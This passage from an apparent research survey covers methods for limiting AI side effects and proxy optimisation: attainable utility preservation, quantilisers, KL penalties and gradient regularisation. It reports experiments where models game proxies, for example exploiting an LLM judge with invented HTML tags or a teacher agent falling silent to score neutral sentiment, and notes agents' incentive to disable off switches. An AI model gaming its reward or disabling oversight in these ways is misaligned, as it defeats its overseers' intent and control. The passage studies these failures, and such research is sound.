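| | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 773 |
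| | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 978 |
| Remove patterns | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 69 |
| | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 153 |
| | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 562 |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 867 |
| | 1 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 996 |
| | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1,001 |

In the removal task without spawners, a weight of 1 reduced side effects by about 30% and performance by about 8%, which is a reasonable tradeoff. A weight of 2 reduced side effects by 63%, but it also reduced performance by 30% and made episodes eight times as long as with no penalty. The tradeoff was much worse with spawners, because the random yellow cells kept triggering the penalty whatever the agent did. At a weight of 1.5, the agent did almost nothing.

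The penalty also caused new damage. In the removal task with spawners, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised disruption of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because destroying the spawners kept the level closer to its starting state. In a task where the agent only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 reduced its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing its side effects.

### A single auxiliary reward

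In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried AUP in SafeLife. They couldn't give every state a random reward as before, because a level can have billions of states and the agent would never learn the Q-values. Instead, they had the agent take random actions for 100,000 steps and used its observations to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder compressed each view of the grid into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward.

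The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this reward, and the remaining 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty. The penalty weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. If the weight is too high early, the agent may learn to stand still before it has learned anything useful.

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with four other agents. Two had no penalty and used standard algorithms, one PPO and the other DQN. The third had a penalty for changes from the starting state, much like Wainwright and Eckersley's. The fourth used a version of AUP without an autoencoder, in which the auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image.

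| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, fewer green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

The agent penalized for changes from the starting state did better than AUP at avoiding side effects in the removal task and in the level with more green cells, but it earned less reward on every task and usually none when there were spawners. Its penalty applied to every displaced crate, including those the agent could move back, which AUP penalized only slightly.

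Wainwright and Eckersley expected that avoiding side effects would always reduce performance, but on two of the four tasks AUP earned more reward than PPO. This is possible because a trained agent is rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty helped the agent learn, though they didn't know why a goal unrelated to the task would help.

One reason to read these results cautiously is that the agents were tested on the same eight levels they had trained on. In separate experiments on the easier creation task, Turner and colleagues varied the number of levels. With eight levels, AUP kept 98% of PPO's reward and caused about 52% of its side effects. When every episode used a new level, the version of AUP that kept the full reward caused about 78% as many side effects as PPO. AUP therefore still reduces side effects on unfamiliar levels, but by much less than in the headline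 results.

AUP was also sensitive to its settings:

| Setting changed | Value | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one auxiliary reward, final weight 0.1) | | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| Final penalty weight | 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| | 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of auxiliary rewards | 2 | 29.6 | 2.42 |
| | 4 | 9.6 | 3.77 |
| | 8 | 0.2 | 1.27 |

With four auxiliary rewards, the agent earned less and did more damage, the opposite of what extra auxiliary rewards had done in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues did not explain why. One possibility is that the extra rewards added almost no information. The autoencoder produced only one number, so any further reward built from it was at best a rescaled copy of the first. The agent still had to learn separate Q-values for each copy, and errors in those values may have made the penalty worse.

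The reviewers of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) were impressed that any side-effect penalty worked at this scale, but one doubted how easily it would transfer to realistic settings. There may be no obvious action that counts as doing nothing, and it may not be practical to let an agent act at random for a long time before it learns the penalty. A household robot that acts at random for 100,000 steps could break every vase before it learned to value them. AUP doesn't prevent mistakes during training, since it only affects the agent's final behaviour.

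### Why random goals might work

Preserving an agent's ability to pursue a random reward function can, surprisingly, protect vases, even though the reward has nothing to do with them. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that the best achievable returns under different rewards tend to rise and fall together. Damage that closes off many options is bad for most goals, including randomly chosen ones.

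The room with two unrepairable vases shows how this could work. The room has four possible states, and breaking one vase puts two of them permanently out of reach. Suppose a random reward gives each state a number between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about the best state it can reach and stay in. There is a 50% chance that this state is one of the two lost when a vase breaks, in which case the break lowers the highest reward the agent can get. With five independent random rewards, the chance that the break lowers the highest attainable value of none of them is 1 in 32.

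In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a 2019 discussion that Turner started, Krakovna argued that this would fail outside gridworlds because random goals in the real world would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Heat, air currents and other things nobody cares about would then dominate a penalty based on those goals.

In the same room, the best random reward averages 0.8 when the agent has four states to choose from and 0.67 when it has two, so breaking a vase lowers the average by about 0.13. Suppose the room also has ten irrelevant on-off details that the agent can set however it likes, such as which way each of ten dust particles faces. The agent can then reach 4,096 states before the vase breaks and 2,048 afterwards. The best reward averages very close to 1 in both cases, and breaking the vase lowers it by only about 0.0002, because the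 agent can nearly always make up for the vase by arranging the dust.

An agent that can't perceive dust won't have this problem, because all the arrangements look the same to it. But Krakovna pointed out that people also have trouble perceiving some things that matter, such as poisonous gas, so limiting an agent to human perception could be dangerous. Krakovna preferred to choose auxiliary rewards that cover a broad sample of what people care about and rely on the agent to generalize. Turner and colleagues had similarly suggested training a factory robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using the Q-values from those jobs as the auxiliary rewards for a more ambitious one.

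The SafeLife results fit Krakovna's objection fairly well. The autoencoder's number was random in that nobody chose its meaning, but the network learned it from patterns on the grid. The random sum of pixels, which was closer to an arbitrary goal, worked well in the levels with spawners but reduced side effects only slightly in the other three tasks. Some structure in the auxiliary reward seems to matter, even if nobody has to design it by hand.

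Attainable utility has an advantage over reachability because the world is too complicated for anyone to return to exactly the same state. As Krakovna noted, an auxiliary reward for the presence of vases still distinguishes a future with vases from one without, even if the two futures share no exact state.

Other critics doubted that an agent could be useful under a penalty that contains no information about human values. Rohin Shah argued that an impact measure can't easily be independent of values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do something worthwhile. A commenter on Turner's 2018 post gave the example of a constant penalty of 1.01 in a setting where no task is worth more than 1. This penalty meets almost all of the criteria Turner had proposed for a good impact measure, but an agent with it never does anything.

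### Deriving side effects from later tasks

With AUP, the penalty came first and the reasons why it works came later. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues instead started from the reason side effects matter, which is that people will later want the agent to do other things in the same place. If the agent breaks a vase while carrying a box, it can't put flowers in the vase tomorrow.

They model this as a current task followed by one unknown future task, which begins in whatever state the agent has left. Each possible future task is to reach some goal state. The agent receives an extra reward for how quickly it could do so:

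$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T) = \beta\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\, \gamma^{N_i(s_T)}.$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, and $N_i(s_T)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that task's goal from the current state. If chance is involved, the formula uses the expected value of the last factor. β sets how much the future task matters. $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then, because Krakovna and colleagues interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the current task ends at any given step. They made every state an equally likely goal. If the starting state were the only possible goal, the formula would reduce to a reward for being able to undo everything.

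On its own, this reward encourages the agent to interfere. Suppose γ is 0.9 and one future task is to fetch the sushi from the conveyor belt. If the agent takes the sushi before the customer can eat it, the agent can complete that task in two steps, which is worth 0.81. If the customer eats the sushi, the task is impossible and worth nothing.

To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent, which starts from the state the world would be in under the inaction baseline. Both agents pursue the future task, and the reward arrives only when both have finished. The last factor becomes

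$$\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\; N_i(s'_T))}.$$

The reference agent can never fetch the sushi, because the customer has eaten it, so the real agent gains nothing by taking it. Suppose another future task is to put flowers in a vase that the reference agent can reach in three steps. This task is worth 0.73, and the real agent loses all of that if it breaks the vase. It gains nothing by moving the vase closer, since it would have to wait for the reference agent. In a world without chance, this method produces the same incentives as relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues proved that it creates no incentive to interfere, but their proof doesn't cover worlds with chance.

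They tested the reward on their earlier gridworlds and on versions of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which an agent collects coins and can get boxes stuck against walls. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
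| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the ability to return to the start failed for the same reason as unreachability. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent lost the whole extra reward at once and had no reason to be careful with the boxes. The future-task reward still depended on whether a box was stuck, even after the agent collected a coin. The neural network avoided about three-quarters of the side effects with two boxes and two-thirds with three, which is promising for a larger world but well short of the exact method.

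The experimenters chose β without using the hidden side-effect score, which makes these results more realistic than the earlier comparison of baselines. They used the highest value that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or at least 90% of it for the neural network. A designer could do the same if it were safe to watch the agent fail at low values.

However, the future-task reward, like truncated relative reachability, ignores gains in ability, so the agent would presumably disable an off switch whenever its current task required it. AUP with absolute changes, by contrast, discourages this.

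### Work since 2020

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) connects the two approaches. In its model, an agent acts for a while before learning the true objective. Until then, its best strategy is to preserve its ability to complete a wide range of plausible true objectives. Side-effect penalties, including AUP, can be compared by how well the agent is expected to do after it learns the objective. Considering only plausible objectives helps with Krakovna's objection, because no one is likely to want a particular arrangement of dust. But deciding which objectives are plausible requires at least a rough idea of human values.

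Both methods also measure what the agent itself can still do, which may change differently from what other people can do. A robot that locks its owner out of the kitchen but keeps the key loses almost none of its own options. *Be Considerate* (2021) therefore has the agent consider how its actions affect what others in the same environment can achieve. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which also uses SafeLife, lets designers choose the side-effect measure, so they could combine it with AUP.

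In a later review, TurnTrout considered a more radical change, in which the agent is penalized for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. This targets the pursuit of power directly and doesn't need random goals, but it no longer seems to protect vases. When a reviewer of the SafeLife study suggested using the task reward as the auxiliary reward, Turner and colleagues tried it and found about as many side effects as with no penalty.

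*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three problems with the original method before generalizing it: designers have to compute optimal Q-values for every auxiliary reward, they have no principled way to choose the penalty weight, and they get no guarantee about how often the agent will cause harm. The SafeLife experiments illustrate the second problem, since raising the final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the reward by more than half.

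Turner also became less hopeful about using such penalties to restrain advanced AI. If a penalty slows a system down, its developers have a reason to weaken the penalty, a risk that Turner and colleagues raise in the SafeLife study. A single developer who weakens it too far could cause a catastrophe, even if every other developer has avoided one. Turner came to value the research mainly for clarifying what impact and power are, and why so many different goals would lead an agent to seek power.

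## Can an agent be held close to behaviour that is already trusted?

Impact penalties need a formula for how much an agent has changed the world. A designer who lacks one may still have many examples of people doing the job acceptably, and can keep the agent close to those. Quantilisers do this by capping how much more often the agent may take an action than those people would. KL penalties, which language-model developers have used for years, reduce the agent's reward more the further it departs, on average, from a reference policy.

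### Picking at random from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser as an alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a reference distribution, such as the trades a human trader might make, weighted by how likely the trader is to make each one. It ranks these trades by proxy score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the probability, and picks at random within that fraction. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best 10% of what the trader might do. With q = 1, it imitates the trader, and as q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring trade the trader would ever make.

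Taylor's guarantee follows from a simple property of this procedure, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma. Let $D(a)$ be the reference probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ the quantiliser's. Discarding the low-scoring actions and rescaling the rest multiplies any probability by at most 1/q, so $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. Now let $c(a)$ be any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of. Then

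$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

If the trader's actions do £5 of unnoticed harm on average, a 0.1-quantiliser's actions do at most £50 on average. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is, and however badly the designers chose the proxy.

Taylor also proved that no agent with this guarantee can expect a higher proxy score than a quantiliser. The 1/q limit must hold for every possible cost, including one that is 1 for a single action $a$ and 0 for all others, so the probability of any action $a$ can't exceed $D(a)/q$. An agent maximises its expected proxy score under these caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantiliser does.

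MIRI compares quantilisers with *satisficers*, which accept any action that scores above some threshold. A satisficer might build a maximiser to do its work, since a maximiser would easily pass the threshold. A quantiliser would rarely build one, as long as the people whose actions make up its reference distribution rarely do. This protection is weaker if those people are software engineers who regularly build optimisers.

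A quantiliser is fairly easy to approximate for a single choice. A developer can draw 100 replies from a trusted language model, score them, and pick one of the best ten at random. Drawing ten replies and using the best one also satisfies the tenfold limit, because a reply can't be chosen unless it is among the ten, and the chance of that is at most ten times its reference probability.

### Rotten apples and long weeks

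The limit is a multiple of the harm the reference would do, so the reference has to be very safe to begin with. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Suppose there are 1,000 apples and the rotten one has the highest proxy score. A maximiser always takes it, and a person choosing at random takes it 0.1% of the time. A 0.01-quantiliser picks at random from the ten highest-scoring apples, so it takes the rotten one 10% of the time. If the ten highest-scoring apples were all rotten, it would take a rotten one every time.

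The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many choices in a row. Suppose a broker makes one trade a day and picks a very risky one 10% of the time. One risky trade does no harm, but five in a row bankrupt the firm. With this broker, that happens in one five-day week out of 100,000. If risky trades have the best proxy scores, a 0.1-quantiliser that chooses afresh each day makes a risky trade every day and bankrupts the firm in the first week. Over n steps, the risk can increase by a factor of up to (1/q)^n, which here is 10^5, or 100,000.

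The agent could instead quantilise over whole weeks, picking at random from the best 10% of the weeks the broker might have. This restores the tenfold limit, so a ruinous week has a probability of at most one in 10,000. But the same limit applies to a brilliant week. If the broker makes an excellent trade 10% of the time, a week of five excellent trades is as rare as a ruinous one, so the quantiliser will almost never produce it.

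Daily choices are much safer if each day's harm depends only on that day's trade, because the total expected harm then stays within 1/q times the broker's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalises this case to environments where actions affect later states, and writes the unknown cost as a penalty term in the reward. The resulting policy can depend on the current state alone, like an ordinary optimal policy. The method doesn't help in the broker example unless the state records how many risky trades the firm has already made.

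Taylor's guarantee assumes that the proxy can only overstate how good an action is. Suppose half of a doctor's usual treatments have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half have a hidden harm of 100, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful treatments have higher proxy scores, a 0.5-quantiliser chooses only those and causes a hidden harm of 100 every time. Carey proves that a weaker guarantee holds if hidden benefits have a known upper limit. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the reference has any guarantee.

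In an early test, Carey compared quantilisers with imitators and reward maximisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty proxies. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its proxy reward was how far it leaned forward, so the maximiser leaned over and fell. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and nudged the table to keep it there. The quantilisers learned by imitating the best-scoring recordings of human play, and did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q at 0.01. In pinball, the one task that satisfied the assumptions of Taylor's theorem, they did somewhat worse than imitation, possibly because Carey had only 380 pinball recordings and the best eighth of those is fewer than 50.

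Interest in building quantilisers has been limited since then. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind judge that limiting how strongly an agent optimises would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure, because the limit applies to all of the agent's planning, risky or not. A commenter on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought calls how to train a quantiliser an open problem. Sampling from a trusted model works for short replies, but it takes a great deal of compute for a long plan if good plans are rare.

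### The penalty in language-model training

Developers call the training of a language model against a reward model *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They usually start with a model that has learned to predict text and, often, to imitate good answers. To stop it from drifting too far from that starting point, they subtract a KL penalty. For a given prompt, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[r(z)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

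where $r(z)$ is the proxy reward for reply $z$, $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and β is the penalty weight.

This problem has an exact solution, which Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives. Making a reply slightly more likely adds reward at the rate $r(z)$ and adds penalty at the rate $\beta(\log(\pi(z)/\pi_0(z)) + 1)$. At the best policy, the difference between these rates has to be the same for every reply, since otherwise the model could do better by moving probability from one reply to another. Rearranging gives

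$$\pi(z) = \frac{\pi_0(z)\, e^{r(z)/\beta}}{\sum_{z'} \pi_0(z')\, e^{r(z')/\beta}}.$$

The best policy can therefore still give any reply the reference might give, but it shifts the odds towards higher-scoring ones. If one reply scores 0.2 more than another, its relative odds rise by a factor of about 7.4 when β is 0.1 and by a factor of nearly 500 million when β is 0.01.

When every reward lies between 0 and 1, no reply can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before. This guarantee is like the quantiliser's, but at β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000.

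### One prompt, three replies

Gans gives an example that allows a direct comparison. A model can answer a prompt in three ways.

| Reply | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The proxy weights true value at 60% and an irrelevant feature at 40%, and that feature is very strong in reply C. The proxy and true value are positively correlated under the reference policy, so someone who checked the proxy on typical replies would probably be satisfied. Reply C is the exception, and the reference policy rarely produces it.

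| Agent | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| Maximiser | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.82 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.78 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.002 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.40 |

The quantiliser does well because C can make up at most 4% of the top half, twice its original share, and A makes up nearly all the rest. The KL penalty does almost as well at its best weight, about 0.035, which gives an average true value of 0.86.

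Both methods fail if the designer chooses the wrong setting. A quantiliser with q = 0.04 picks C half the time and gets 0.65, and one with q = 0.02 always picks C. The designer can't detect the failure from the proxy reward, because its average keeps rising as the KL weight falls, from 0.55 for the reference to 0.59, 0.62 and 0.64. To find the best setting, someone has to judge how good the replies really are.

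The example also shows the difference between capping a ratio and capping an average. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 always has a KL divergence of at most log 2, or about 0.69. But a policy that only has to keep its KL divergence below 0.69 could choose C up to 34% of the time, compared with the quantiliser's 4%.

### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows a more extreme version of this weakness. Under some conditions, a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference, yet do no better than the reference at what people want.

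The conditions concern how rare very large rewards are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as $1/t^2$ does. Suppose the proxy rewards for the reference policy's replies are heavy-tailed. A new policy matches the reference, except that it gives replies with rewards above some huge threshold $t$ more often, a fraction $10/t$ of the time. Those replies alone add at least 10 to the average reward, since $10/t$ times $t$ is 10.

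The KL penalty for this is roughly the new frequency multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which it has increased. The new frequency falls in inverse proportion to $t$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows much more slowly than $t$, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as $t$ rises. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$, so the penalty stays near 10.

| Threshold t | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL divergence if the tail is 1/t² | KL divergence if the tail is e^(−t) |
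|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 10.00 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.000017 | 10.00 |

Replacing 10 with a million doesn't change the argument, because a high enough threshold still makes the divergence as small as desired. If the enormous rewards come from errors in the proxy, the policy gives ordinary replies almost all the time and very occasionally one that the reward model rates extremely highly. As long as true value is light-tailed, the policy's average true value ends up no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though their theorem shows only that the optimisation fails to raise true value.

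Quantilisers can still have this problem. Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that picks at random among replies whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is what a quantiliser does. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold brings the average true value back to that of the reference, because the highest scores then come almost entirely from errors. If the errors are independent and have light enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold instead increases the average true value without limit.

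To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 replies from a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed, which implies a light tail. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were more ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues then ran an automated search for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 *nats* (units based on natural logarithms), yet its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Because such a large divergence would add so little reward, this way of hacking the reward was effectively ruled out for this model.

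The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but training might not find them. The failure also can't happen in this form when the reward is bounded, as it is when a program marks answers right or wrong. A proxy with bounded rewards can still be unsafe, as in Gans's example, where every reward lies between 0.48 and 0.64. The reassuring result for light tails requires the errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't.

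### An imitator that can't rule things out

So far the reference has been behaviour that people trust. In practice it is usually a model that has learned to imitate people, and its behaviour can differ from the trusted behaviour in ways that matter. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that penalising an agent's KL divergence from such a model may give little protection in unfamiliar situations.

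Suppose a trusted person would never wipe a shared disk, but an imitator gives this a 0.1% chance because it hasn't seen enough data to rule it out. Imitators are usually trained to minimise the KL divergence from the person to the imitator, which here is only 0.001 nats, so this counts as an excellent imitation. An agent that wipes the disk half the time has a divergence of about 2.8 nats from the imitator, which many limits on divergence would allow, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

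A good imitator should be unsure in situations that its data don't cover. Cohen and colleagues prove what this uncertainty can lead to in an ideal imitator, which weighs every computer program that might describe how people act. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so simpler explanations count for more.

1. Take any program that describes ordinary human behaviour. There is a slightly longer one that describes the same behaviour until some event E occurs, and the pursuit of maximum reward from then on.
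2. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program starts with 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
3. Until E happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weights.
4. When E does happen, the imitator therefore still gives a probability of roughly 2^(−Δ) to a switch to reward-seeking. An agent that makes the switch has a total KL divergence of at most about Δ bits from the imitator, however long it continues.

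The agent incurs most of this penalty at the start. Once it has acted strangely for a while, the imitator predicts more of the same, so continuing adds little to the penalty. If Δ is 20 bits, the total is about 14 nats, or 0.000014 nats per step over a million steps.

More training data helps very little. As the data grows, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions absent from enormous datasets.

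The size of Δ depends on the length of the shortest program that can describe the event, the reward and the target level of reward. An instruction to add up the reward signal is very short, but a reward model with billions of parameters may not be, and the theorem is much less alarming if Δ runs to millions of bits. Real language models are also not ideal imitators, so Cohen and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in one.

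The experimenters trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, and rewarded it according to how positive a separate sentiment model rated the student's replies. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. In earlier attempts, an ordinary KL penalty had either failed to restrain the agent or stopped it from learning, so they gave it a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token episode.

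The agents learned to say nothing. If the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used part of it at the start to establish the silence and some more to switch from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the episode. After that, staying silent used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably.

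A budget of 10 nats roughly means that the agent's behaviour should be no rarer than one conversation in 22,000 under the reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in Mixtral's training data answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often. They therefore think the agent was probably further from real human behaviour than from Mixtral's imitation of it. When the experimenters lengthened the episodes without raising the budget, empty replies became more frequent with 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10. The longer episodes lowered the average divergence per token but did not make the agent behave more normally, which is good evidence that developers should watch the total divergence.

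GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as a judge, rated the untrained teacher above the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent in 85%. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple, unusual pattern while diverging little from it. It doesn't test whether near-maximal reward is generally simple to pursue, which the theorem also requires.

Total variation distance can be a worse constraint than KL divergence, because it limits how much probability an agent may move in total but not which actions the probability moves to. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximise the proxy, even if the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least prevents the agent from doing anything the reference would never do.

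Their remedy is a *pessimistic* imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. Suppose one model gives a driver a 0.9 probability of braking and a 0.1 probability of swerving, while another gives 0.6 and 0.4. The pessimistic imitator uses 0.6 for braking and 0.1 for swerving, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Keeping an agent within a KL budget of this imitator then guarantees that it is within the same budget of the person.

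Cohen and colleagues took this imitator from earlier work, which proved that requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a realistic model. An ensemble of ordinary models might approximate it, though the guarantee fails if all its members make the same mistake.

### Dropping the penalty, or replacing it

Developers have disagreed since 2025 about whether to keep the KL term. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer, while the team behind Kimi kept it to make training more stable. The argument for dropping it is that it slows learning and keeps the model close to where it started, and that these drawbacks outweigh its benefit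 when the reward is hard to fool.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this with small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a program checked the final answer and the format. In the other, a second language model was given the right answer and judged correctness. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model actually solved.

| Training | Program checks, 0.5 billion parameters | Program checks, 1.5 billion | Model judges, 0.5 billion | Model judges, 1.5 billion |
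|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered accuracy for the smaller model and made almost no difference for the larger one. When a model judged the answers instead, training without the penalty left the larger model far worse than before. In such runs, the judge's scores rose sharply as the models learned to exploit it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. These results support dropping the penalty only when the check is reliable.

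Some problems remain even with a reliable check. On a harder mathematics set, a model trained with no penalty kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250, but its accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3% by step 1,000.

The last row of the table shows *gradient regularisation*, the replacement that Ackermann and colleagues propose. The gradient measures how quickly the average proxy reward changes as training adjusts the model's parameters. Penalising its squared size steers training towards broad, flat peaks in the proxy. They reason that true quality rarely changes abruptly between similar replies, so a narrow spike in the proxy is probably an error.

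The method also beat a KL penalty when the reward came from a learned reward model. A 3-billion-parameter model won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers, against 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. But the method lets the model move any distance from trusted behaviour as long as the peak is flat, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a flat peak can also be wrong. The largest model in these tests had 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works at the scale of leading models.

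A less drastic change is to keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current model. If training finds the best policy each time, i rounds at weight β give the same result as one round at β/i. In the example with three replies, ten rounds at 0.1 would match one round at 0.01, and 50 would match one at 0.002, where the model almost always gives the worst reply. In real training the outcome can be much better. On a summarisation task, resets raised one small model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and Ackermann and colleagues could not get the same gain by lowering β. They attribute the difference to training for longer in each round, which tends to settle on flatter peaks. Resets made no real difference for the largest Qwen model in that comparison.

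In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply the penalty selectively. They trained image generators on proxy rewards, such as whether a program can read the words the prompt asked for. When the penalty is too weak, a generator produces legible words in noisy, blurry pictures. GARDO compares each image's rank under the proxy with its average rank under two other reward models. If an image beats 95% of its batch on the proxy but an average of only 35% on the others, the 60-point gap marks it as suspicious.

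He and colleagues found that penalising only the most suspicious images, about 10% of each batch, was enough to prevent reward hacking, so the generator could learn freely from the rest. They also update the reference during training. This partly answers Google DeepMind's objection that limits on optimisation restrict everything an agent does. The penalty depends on disagreement between reward models, so it works only if the other models don't share the proxy's flaw. If three models all gave high scores to oversaturated pictures, their scores would agree and the penalty would not apply.

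## Is it better to penalise unfamiliar outcomes than unfamiliar actions?

A KL penalty on actions compares what the agent's policy and a reference policy would do in the same situation. An agent can act almost as the reference policy would at every step and still end up in states that policy rarely reaches.

Suppose a robot works in a kitchen with a door to a garage, and the robot can't leave the garage once it enters. At each step in the kitchen, the reference policy goes through the door 0.1% of the time and a new policy 5% of the time. In the garage, both behave identically. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot spends 9% of its discounted time in the garage under the reference policy and 83% under the new one. The KL divergence between the policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states the new policy visits, is only 0.025 nats, while the KL divergence between their distributions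 over states is 1.57 nats.

A large change in actions can also leave outcomes unchanged. Suppose the robot opens a cupboard at every step, and the reference policy uses the left arm 99% of the time while a new policy uses the right arm 99% of the time. If the state doesn't record which arm opened the cupboard, both policies visit exactly the same states, but their actions differ by 4.5 nats. An action penalty is therefore about 180 times larger for the change of arm than for the drift into the garage. Raising the penalty weight doesn't help, because it discourages the harmless change even more.

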